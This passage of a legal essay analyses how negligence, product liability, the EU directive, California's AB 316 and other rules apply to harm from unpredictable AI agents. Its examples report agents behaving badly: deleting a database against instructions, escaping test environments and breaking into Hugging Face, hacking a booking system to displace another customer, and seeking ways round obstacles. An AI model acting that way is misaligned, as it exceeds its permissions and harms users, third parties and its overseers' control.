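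The company doesn't need to know the failure rate precisely either. The step would be worth its cost as long as the agent failed more than once in 225,000 runs, so the company would still be negligent if the true rate were a quarter of its estimate. A year without a wrongful deletion would be a weak defence, because at one failure in 50,000 runs, about one company in seven would have none in 100,000 runs.

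According to Abungu, Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland object that if nobody can forecast all the ways an AI system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safety measures would be enough. This is a better argument than Bathaee's, because a defendant can't breach a duty by omitting a precaution that nobody could have thought of. But confirmation steps, backups and limited permissions protect data against deletions with many different causes, so people can choose these precautions without foreseeing each cause.

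The clinic must also prove that the missing precaution made a difference. If the confirmation step prevents nine in ten wrongful deletions, it would more likely than not have saved the clinic's records, which is normally enough proof in a civil court. A step that prevented only four in ten would still justify its cost of $200,000 a year, because it would save $400,000. But each client would struggle to prove that the step would have saved their own files, so the company might escape liability for omitting a precaution it plainly should have taken.

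Courts seldom make this calculation explicitly, and some legal scholars think it is the wrong test when someone could be physically injured. Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that people should do more to prevent such injuries than a comparison of costs and benefits would require. The comparison is more appropriate for lost data, where the harm is largely financial.

Now suppose a perfect forecast shows that run number 61,204 will delete a client's only records. The operations manager reads it and lets the run go ahead. The probability of harm from that run is now 1, and he could avoid a loss of $500,000 by cancelling it. His decision is more than negligent, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, a person intends a harm if he wants it or knows that it is substantially certain to result from what he does.

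In the best-known illustration, *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair, and a woman who was about to sit on it fell and broke her hip. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he had committed battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he didn't want her to get hurt.

The manager's knowledge could therefore turn a case of carelessness into one of intentional wrongdoing. A court might add punitive damages, and the company's insurer might refuse to pay, since liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected.

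The company already knew that wrongful deletions would happen. Over ten years, it should expect 20, and the chance of none is about one in 500 million. The *Restatement* treats knowing that a harm is substantially certain as intending it, but only when people know that they will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small group of potential victims in one place. Without that limit, every large carmaker would count as an intentional killer, and the company would seem to have intended the deletions all along.

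Matthias dismissed the idea that error rates settle who is responsible. In negligence law, an error rate can be enough to prove that a company was careless, but not that it intended the harm. The clinic could win without perfect prediction, though perfect prediction would change the kind of fault and probably how severely a court dealt with it.

Perfect prediction might also be available but not worth buying. Suppose the company could catch every wrongful deletion by rehearsing each run on a copy of the disk, at $5 a run or $500,000 a year. If it already has the confirmation step, only one wrongful deletion gets through every five years, at an average cost of $100,000 a year. A reasonable company could decline to spend $500,000 a year to save $100,000. A client whose files were wrongly deleted would then have no claim in negligence, even though the deletion was predictable given the input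 and the company could have foreseen it by rehearsing the run. She might still have a claim under her contract or under strict liability rules, which require payment without proof of fault.

### Proposals for AI agents

In *Liability of AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch thinks negligence law needs refinement but no overhaul. According to Abungu's summary, Herbosch would allow courts to hold a developer or user liable as long as a reasonable one would have foreseen the category of harm. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, similarly wants courts to interpret proximate cause generously when a developer could have anticipated the general risk but not the specific harm. Both positions are close to the House of Lords' approach in *Hughes*.

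Abungu accepts this but thinks it helps too late in the case. He imagines a hospital where an AI agent that schedules operations mistakenly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. In a state that examines duty as closely as New York does, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an odd interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. If the judge agreed, a jury would never consider whether the developer had tested the agent properly.

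Abungu therefore proposes that courts deciding whether a developer owed a duty should treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's autonomous agent. An agent is misaligned if its actions conflict with what people intended. The patient's family would no longer have to show that anyone could have foreseen this scheduling error, but they would still have to prove breach and proximate cause.

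Abungu justifies the rule by arguing that developers are responsible for their agents' unpredictability. They make "abstraction choices", such as specifying a goal and letting a system learn how to reach it, because this gets better results than writing every rule by hand. In his view, it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. He says they could choose more transparent designs, such as decision trees or rule-based systems.

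Abungu overstates this choice for many tasks. A decision tree can't read a technician's loosely worded request and work out which of a million files he means, so the alternative to an unpredictable agent may be no agent. But the argument doesn't depend on a transparent alternative, because a developer who can't make an agent predictable still chooses whether to release it and for what purposes, just as a deployer chooses whether to delegate to it.

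Abungu limits the rule to personal injury, so it would not help the clinic recover the cost of its lost records. It might help a patient who is allergic to penicillin but is given it because the note of her allergy was in the deleted folder. She could get her case against the software maker to a jury without first proving that anyone should have foreseen the deletion.

The people best placed to foresee harm may also prefer not to look for it. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't foresee what AI systems will do, partly because they expect anything that talks like a human to behave like one. Developers could learn more through testing, but they have little incentive to test because a company that discovers a danger can no longer claim ignorance.

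Rane's remedy is to have courts start from two presumptions: that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could well harm someone. A company could rebut them with evidence such as

- a published analysis of how the system behaves and fails
- tests by independent people on a representative sample of real uses
- data and code that outsiders can check
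- a fresh review whenever someone puts the system to a new use.

Rane also wants courts to ask whether the company suppressed any unpleasant results.

A rule like this would reward companies for looking for dangers. It would also make it easier to settle arguments about how specifically to describe the danger a company should have foreseen. Rane discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after failing to allow for jaywalkers. He asks whether a company should be able to plead ignorance if its car is dangerous to jaywalkers, or only to red-headed jaywalkers. Anyone who sends a car onto public roads should expect jaywalkers. A company could plausibly say it had never thought of red-headed ones, but it might have noticed the danger if it had tested the car on a representative sample of pedestrians.

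Rane exaggerates in saying that the main developers publish no tests of how their models go wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish documents describing such tests, though the companies decide what to include. The presumption against using AI wherever it could well harm someone also seems too strong. A hospital shouldn't have to overcome a presumption of wrongdoing for using a system that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors.

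Even after thorough testing, the relevant knowledge may be split among different parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites Fraser and Suzor's argument in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control at the same time. It also describes why this is hard to achieve. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them. Users know what they are using an agent for but may never hear about the failures developers have found.

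The clinic's loss could easily have happened because the relevant knowledge was split between two companies. Perhaps the software maker knew that the agent treats "old" in a name as a sign that nobody needs the contents, and the storage company knew that clients name folders however they like. Anyone who knew both facts would have seen the danger. Negligence law can respond by expecting the software maker to warn its customers and the storage company to ask questions. A reasonable company in either position might have done so, and the clinic could then blame each for knowing too little. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that regulation based on human foresight may become increasingly unworkable.

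### The English statement of July 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how English courts would probably treat non-deliberate harm by AI. Barristers wrote it for the taskforce, which is government-backed and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. The final version came out in July 2026. It doesn't bind the courts, but few cases about AI have reached them, so judges are likely to consult it.

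The taskforce defines AI as autonomous technology and treats an unpredictable relationship between input and output as one mark of autonomy. It still considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage and infers that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The taskforce's exception is narrow because it requires the kind of act to be unforeseeable, not just the particular act. But judges still have to decide what kind of act occurred, and they could disagree, as they did over the boat.

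Developers could also argue that an AI system that learns a new behaviour breaks the chain of causation, as a freak storm might. According to HSF Kramer, the taskforce thought in its January 2026 draft that courts would be slow to accept this.

The taskforce is much more lenient towards companies that build general-purpose models, known as foundation models. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that developers of narrow applications and careless users will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a foundation model will usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. People can use such a model for almost anything, so it may be hard to show that its developer should have foreseen a particular use. On this view, the firm that built the storage company's maintenance agent is more likely to be liable than the firm whose model the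 agent runs on.

Abungu's argument leads to the opposite conclusion. A company that builds a model for every purpose has chosen not to know what people will do with it, and on Abungu's reasoning it shouldn't benefit from that ignorance. The taskforce was describing English law and Abungu wants to reform American law, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they disagree about whether a developer who gives up foresight in exchange for a larger market should be held responsible for the consequences. The taskforce's position seems fair for a use nobody could have imagined, but less fair for deleting files, an obvious thing for an agent to do whatever its purpose.

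The statement may also discourage some precautions. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks an application's developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against issuing such updates. A&O Shearman replies that a developer who issued none would risk breaching any duty it had, and would make an accident more likely.

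The final version adds a point about the problem of many hands. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the principle of "material contribution", which applies when several parties each breach a duty and together cause a single harm, although no one breach was necessary or sufficient for it. A claimant may then need to prove only that a party's breach contributed materially to the damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this to AI. If each cut was careless, the principle would undermine the excuse of the ten department heads who each cut a day from the storage company's waiting period. The same would be true of ten separate companies in their position.

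The taskforce is less sure that claimants will always be able to prove causation. According to the Law Gazette, it says "liability gaps" may emerge when autonomous systems make decisions. Proving causation requires explaining an act afterwards rather than predicting it. A&O Shearman notes that simulations comparing different inputs or safeguards may help with this. If the maintenance agent is repeatable and the company has kept a copy of the disk, an expert could run the job again with different instructions and see whether the records survive. Reproducing an agent's behaviour may therefore help a claimant even if nobody could have foreseen that behaviour.

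### After the first incident

What a reasonable person should foresee changes as people learn about accidents. In 1947, two men in an English hospital were paralysed from the waist down after receiving a spinal anaesthetic. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. The men lost their case, *Roe v Minister of Health*, in the Court of Appeal in 1954 because nobody knew of this danger in 1947. Lord Denning said that the court must not look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital would be negligent if it made the same mistake after 1951, when a textbook warned of the danger.

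AI developers also had a warning in the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' systems. *The Times* reported on 22 July that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. By November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed escapes from test environments among the incidents that had damaged public trust in AI.

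A developer that runs similar tests after such reports can hardly say that a break-in of this type is unforeseeable. Its agent might use a new method, but that would be no more of an excuse than the exploding paraffin was. The developer's engineers are also likely to have read about the earlier incidents more closely than anyone else. The first developer's position is less clear. It could compare itself to the hospital in 1947, but that argument would fail if researchers had already warned that an agent might escape from a test, because a published warning can make a harm foreseeable before it first happens.

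One incident shows that something can happen, but not how often it will. A developer might therefore accept that another break-in is foreseeable but argue that it is too unlikely to justify expensive precautions. The owners of two ships damaged in the *Wagon Mound* fire brought a separate claim, which the Privy Council decided in 1966. On the evidence in that case, the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known that there was a slight risk of the oil catching fire, and this time the ship's operators were liable. A reasonable person may sometimes ignore a small risk, but not when the possible damage is great and closing a valve would prevent it. Similarly, a developer that could keep a test away from the internet at little cost might be negligent if it failed to do so, even if the chance of a break-in was remote.

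The owners of the other systems might not recover their losses even if those losses were foreseeable. They would still have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, and English courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an indefinite class of people, especially for purely financial losses.

The break-ins also do little to help the clinic's case, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory's test is a different danger from one that deletes files it has permission to delete. The clinic's lawyers would do better to cite the PocketOS deletion of April 2026. Any company that later gave an agent the power to delete the only copies of its clients' files could have learned from the news that agents sometimes do so.

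## Product liability and other rules that need no prediction of the act

A company can take reasonable care and still cause harm, and negligence law then leaves the loss with the victim. Other rules can shift the loss without proof of carelessness. The most important one for AI agents is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product harms someone. Employers also pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and people who keep dangerous animals pay for the injuries those animals cause. None of these rules requires anyone to have predicted the harmful act, although most of them still depend on foresight in another form.

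### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

In American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, as when a lemonade bottle has a crack and explodes. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the maker is liable "even though all possible care was exercised". This is strict liability, and the victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen the explosion.

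The rule seldom helps against an AI agent, because every copy of an agent is normally identical. If the storage company's copy had been corrupted during download, it would have had a manufacturing defect. But the maintenance agent that deleted the clinic's records was the agent its maker meant to ship. Herbosch (2025) notes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that most harmful AI outputs come from training, so courts usually treat them as design defects.

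Herbosch suggests treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. That would work where the data breaks the developer's own specification, for instance because a contractor labelled thousands of files wrongly. It is harder to apply if the data contained few examples of how dental clinics name their folders, because a cracked bottle can be compared with intact ones, but there is no standard for what a complete set of training data contains.

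Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

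A claimant in California can use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products that people can judge from ordinary experience. For example, people know that a car shouldn't explode while stopped at a traffic light, but few know how its frame should behave in a particular kind of collision.

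Ordinary customers could probably say that a maintenance agent shouldn't destroy the only copy of a folder somebody is using. Under the risk-utility test, the clinic's lawyers could propose an agent that keeps every deleted folder for 30 days. This would use some disk space, but it would have saved the records regardless of why the agent chose that folder.

The third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning. The software maker could have told customers that the agent treats the word "old" as a sign that nobody needs a folder. Herbosch points out that it is hard to write a detailed enough warning for a complex system. A notice that "the agent may delete important files" would be true, but the technician couldn't tell from it which files to move first.

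The *Restatement*'s rules on design and warnings, however, cover only "foreseeable risks of harm". Claims under these rules therefore resemble negligence claims, and the clinic would again have to show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not that the particular deletion was. American courts are also still deciding whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead over a chatbot app that a 14-year-old had used before his suicide.

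### When everyone can predict the danger

A sharp knife is dangerous, but a cook who cuts his finger can't sue the maker for selling it, because he expected it to be sharp. Some courts once applied this reasoning to any obvious danger. In *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), New York's highest court rejected a claim by a man whose hands had gone into the rollers of an onion-topping machine, because anyone could see that the rollers were dangerous.

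The same court abandoned that rule in *Micallef v. Miehle* (1976). A printer had tried to remove a speck from a plate while the press was running, as printers often did to save time, and the press crushed his hand. He knew the danger, but the manufacturer could still be liable if a reasonable design would have included a guard. Under the *Restatement*, courts now treat the obviousness of a danger as one factor among several in judging a design. An obvious danger usually removes the duty to warn, since people would learn nothing new from a warning.

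Predictability can therefore help the maker of a harmful agent avoid liability. Suppose one agent deletes every folder whose name begins with "old", as the first page of its manual explains, and this destroys something valuable in about one run in 1,000. A rival agent learns which folders people need and makes such a mistake in only about one run in 50,000, but nobody can predict when. A court that considered only buyers' expectations might find the second agent defective but not the first, even though the first errs about 50 times as often.

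The risk-utility test gives a more sensible result, because the learned agent is evidence that a safer design existed. But a maker that publishes a simple and dangerous rule will have a stronger argument that the storage company should bear the loss, because the company knew the rule and chose to use the agent. Herbosch similarly thinks it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable when a doctor uses a tool knowing its error rate.

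The clinic's owner never read the manual, so the rule wasn't obvious to her, even if it was to the storage company. Her position is more like that of someone standing beside the cook. She would probably do better to sue the company in negligence, and a clearer manual would strengthen her case. The loss remains, but prediction here moves responsibility for it from the maker towards whoever knew about the danger and could have avoided it.

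### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the old rules covered products sold before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording so that the new rules cover that day.

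Under Article 4, software is a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component. A firm whose model runs inside someone else's agent could therefore be liable, and each firm may have to pay the whole sum. The model's maker has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design or the agent maker's instructions. These rules are less favourable to model makers than the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of English negligence law.

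The clinic would probably get nothing, because only human beings can claim and Article 6 limits compensation for lost data to data "not used for professional purposes". That excludes patient records and PocketOS's database. A private customer who lost her family photographs could claim, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) lists data loss among consumers' new grounds for compensation. The patient who reacts to penicillin because her allergy note is gone could also claim, since Article 6 covers personal injury. She would sue the software maker, because the storage company is not a manufacturer unless it built the agent for its own use or substantially modified it.

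A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". A court must consider, among other things, how people could foreseeably use the product, what other products they could be expected to connect to it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer has to think about uses and connections, but a product can be defective even if nobody predicted the act that caused the damage.

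Matthias thought that learning after sale could excuse a manufacturer. In his example, a robot dog learns to gallop and runs into a small child. Under the directive, however, a court would consider the dog's ability to learn when judging whether it was defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from software still under its control. Under Article 4, control includes the ability to supply updates. A manufacturer that can still update the dog would therefore find it hard to escape liability by blaming what the dog learned after sale.

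The patient must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. That could be nearly impossible if nobody can explain why the agent deleted the file, so Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

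A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her allegation is likely to be true. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. An agent too opaque for anyone to explain is therefore now mainly a problem for the manufacturer, which must produce evidence that the presumption is wrong.

#### Defects that nobody could discover

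A lack of foresight matters most under Article 11, which gives manufacturers a defence if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, the European Court of Justice held that the same phrase in the 1985 directive refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer or its industry knew. An adviser to the court had given the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find.

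An English case from 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, closely resembles the problem of unpredictable agents. Over 100 people had contracted hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but before a screening test became available, they couldn't tell which bags did. Mr Justice Burton held that the development risks defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could have found the virus in a particular bag.

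If courts read the new directive the same way, a maker that knows its agent wrongly deletes files in one run in 50,000 can't defend itself by saying it didn't know which run would fail. A maker that doesn't know the rate can discover it by testing. At that rate, 150,000 realistic trial runs would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one wrongful deletion. The defence should therefore matter mainly for types of failure that no available test would reveal. It is also narrower for makers that keep control of their products, because the relevant knowledge includes anything anyone learns until that control ends.

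Member states may remove the defence, within limits. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

#### Which countries are ready

All 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

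Germany has since passed its new product liability law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release the governing coalition issued in the week of 8 October. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, had announced the Bundestag vote for that day. Austria is late, and as of 4 December its government had still not put a bill before parliament, though a public consultation had ended on 12 November (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

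The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself create rights against a private company. An Austrian patient who sued a software maker before her country passed its law would have to ask the court to interpret existing rules in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, she might have a claim against the Austrian state for acting late.

### What California's AB 316 forbids

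California has taken a much smaller step with AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The claimant still has to prove every element of negligence or, in a product liability case, a defect and the harm it caused. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, expressly lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". In a letter on the University of San Diego's website, supporters wrote that the bill only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be.

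AB 316 rejects the last step of Matthias's argument, that nobody is liable because the machine acted independently. But a defendant can still use much of the reasoning behind that step. The storage company couldn't tell a Californian jury that the agent had acted on its own, but it could say that no reasonable company would have foreseen this type of loss, and might give the agent's independence as the reason. Judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is the forbidden defence in other words. This will be easier if they ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, because an agent's freedom to choose its own methods does little to make the loss of files unforeseeable.

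### Employers and their employees

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of her work, even if the employer did nothing wrong and didn't predict the act. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock. For no known reason, he turned wheels on the dock wall, which let in water and partly sank the dock. The government had to pay for the damage. Judge Friendly explained that nobody needed to foresee this particular act, because damage by sailors going to and from their ship was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there.

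By the same reasoning, wrongful deletions are a characteristic risk of running agents that delete things. Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Schneier says a company that would be liable for inaccurate summaries by its human writers should not escape liability by replacing them with software.

He cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers, as it was for the rest of its website. But the tribunal found the airline negligent for failing to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so this wasn't liability without fault.

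Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to software because it normally requires an employee who has committed a wrong of her own. If a human technician deleted the clinic's records, a court could ask whether a reasonable technician would have checked the folder first. An agent owes nobody a duty of care. A court could compare the agent with a competent human, but this would excuse any mistake such a human might make, even one that most agents would have avoided. Comparing it with other agents would raise the standard whenever someone released a better one. Legislators could avoid the problem by making deployers pay for all the harm their agents do, but that would be stricter than the rule employers face for their employees.

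### Dogs, horses and wolves

Liability for harm done by animals has never depended on whether the animal did wrong. Under the traditional common law, people who keep wild animals are strictly liable for the harm those animals do. In 1957, an English court held a circus liable for injuries caused by a well-trained elephant that a small dog had frightened, because elephants as a species count as dangerous. The owner of a dog or another domestic animal is strictly liable only if she knew it had a dangerous tendency. Otherwise, a victim must usually prove negligence, though many American states have passed laws that make dog owners pay even for a first bite.

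Knowing an animal's tendency therefore increases liability, even if nobody can predict when the animal will act on it. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several horses in a Devon field took fright one night, broke out onto a main road and collided with a car, badly injuring the driver. Nobody ever found out what had frightened them, and the owners had not been careless about the fence. The House of Lords still held the owners liable, by three votes to two, under a statute that covers dangerous behaviour an animal is known to show in particular circumstances. Everyone who keeps horses knows that they may bolt when they panic.

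If courts treated agents in this way, a company that knew its agent looked for ways round obstacles would be liable for damage the agent caused by doing so, even if nobody had foreseen the particular obstacle, as with the mismatched credentials at PocketOS. But a company that avoided learning about its agent's tendencies might pay less in damages.

Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) describes a proposal to sort AI agents as if they were canines. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, developed it with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. They classify an agent by how dangerous it is and by how "domesticated" it is, meaning how closely it answers to a responsible person or company:

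| | Somebody is responsible for it | Nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot that offers a discount by mistake | Fox: an agent that spreads rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) compares AI agents to animals. Victims of "Pomeranians" and "pit bulls" can sue an owner. The creator of a "fox" might be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness, while perhaps nobody would be liable for a "wolf". Weinstock fears that if agents give each other work through thousands of layers, it could be impossible to connect a harm to any person. He suggests an equivalent of a dog's collar, so that a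 bank's website could refuse any agent that didn't identify its owner.

The proposal bases liability on how dangerous an agent is, whereas the traditional law bases it on what the owner knew. It also treats unowned agents as a separate problem from unpredictability. If an unowned agent stole from one wallet every Monday at nine o'clock, it would be perfectly predictable, but its victims would still have nobody to sue. Being able to trace the agent to an owner would help them even if its behaviour were completely erratic.

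Farrar's real example of a wolf is the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It is less convincing, because although the agents had escaped their makers' control, everybody knows who built and tested them. They are more like a dog that has slipped its lead but still has an owner. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

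### A German court on Google's AI summaries

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on a similar question about statements (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had objected to the AI summaries that Google showed when people searched for them together with the German word for "scam". The summaries answered yes and linked the publishers to firms that trick people into subscriptions. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains that none of the sources Google cited made this connection, and the first didn't mention the publishers.

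Google argued that it was only a search engine. German courts usually hold search engines liable for other people's statements only after the search engines have been notified of an obvious violation. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements. They presented the results in new words and a new structure, contained claims no source had made, and came from a system that Google had introduced and whose algorithms it controlled. If Google had not been responsible, the publishers would have had no one to sue, because the operators of the other websites had never made the claims.

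The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law allows such an order without proof of fault, so the publishers didn't have to show that Google could have predicted what its system would write. Google argued that machine learning had since changed the summaries, so there was no danger of repetition. The court replied that a recurrence "cannot be reliably ruled out" with such algorithms, so unpredictability, which is an excuse in Matthias's argument, counted against Google.

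The order stops only future statements. To recover damages for lost sales, the publishers would normally have to prove intent or negligence. The court did not decide whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained, because a similar summary appeared on 10 February, after the publishers had complained on 2 February. By then, Google could have checked the summary against its own sources.

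Schneier estimates that Google's AI produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. The figure is too high if many searches produce no summary, but Google can still be certain that its system will make false statements, even though it cannot predict which businesses they will be about.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this approach and mentions decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That seems premature. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle but dismissed the claim because the summary wasn't false. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin trademark and unfair competition case decided on 1 June, four days after the Munich decision. The Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as the search engine's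 own commercial statements, because users understand that they summarise other websites. Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that the Munich decision was not final and that Google planned to appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the question first, in the case from Hamm.

### The case for staying with negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that negligence should remain the main basis of liability for companies that develop foundation models. The first reason is that negligence covers any careless conduct, whereas product liability has limits that fit these models badly. For example, product liability may not apply when a company uses a model only internally. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this. OpenAI was testing the agents, so a court might well conclude that it had not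 yet supplied anyone with a product.

The second reason is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring. Suppose a model saves hospitals $50 million a year, earns its developer $5 million and causes $8 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw the model, and society would lose far more than it saved. A court deciding a negligence case can take the hospitals' savings into account. But if it finds no negligence, the $8 million of losses stays with the people harmed, who may have gained nothing from the model. A compensation fund or a subsidy for the developer could keep the model available without leaving them to bear those losses.

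Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. First, developers would owe a duty of care to people who suffer financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Second, courts would adopt a "malfunction doctrine". If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safe performance people may legitimately expect, the victim could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

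Courts have long made similar inferences about ordinary accidents. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in a Liverpool street. He couldn't say what had gone wrong, but the judges inferred carelessness because barrels don't normally fall out of windows without it. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, would let courts infer fault in the same way when an autonomous car runs a red light. The EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions works similarly, except that courts presume a defect rather than carelessness.

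Axios also describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, the person who lost her place could point out that hacking is a crime when a human does it. She wouldn't have to explain how the model arrived at that method or show that anyone could have predicted it. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

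The clinic's case is less clear. A technician who deletes a folder called "old" after a request for disk space has made a mistake but is hardly a criminal. The clinic would have to argue that people may legitimately expect an agent to check for another copy first. PocketOS would have a better argument, since its agent deleted a database against its instructions.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, releasing or monitoring a system. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

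His doubt is reasonable for most agents. Apart from product liability, the main basis for strict liability in American law is the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement*, such an activity must be uncommon and must create a "foreseeable and highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Office software doesn't qualify, though an experiment with a dangerous model might. The rule also depends on foresight, since even a highly significant risk would not count if nobody could have foreseen it. But Calo is predicting what courts will do, and legislators can choose differently, as the EU has.

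Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough on its own, even with these changes, because fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks, as Rane also argued, and from publishing what they find. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers look for dangers and reduce them.

### Payment without blame

Suppose the allergic patient wins her case against the software maker under the European directive. The maker must compensate her even if its engineers took every reasonable precaution, so the judgment doesn't establish whether anybody wronged her. Danaher's worry about people who want someone to punish would remain.

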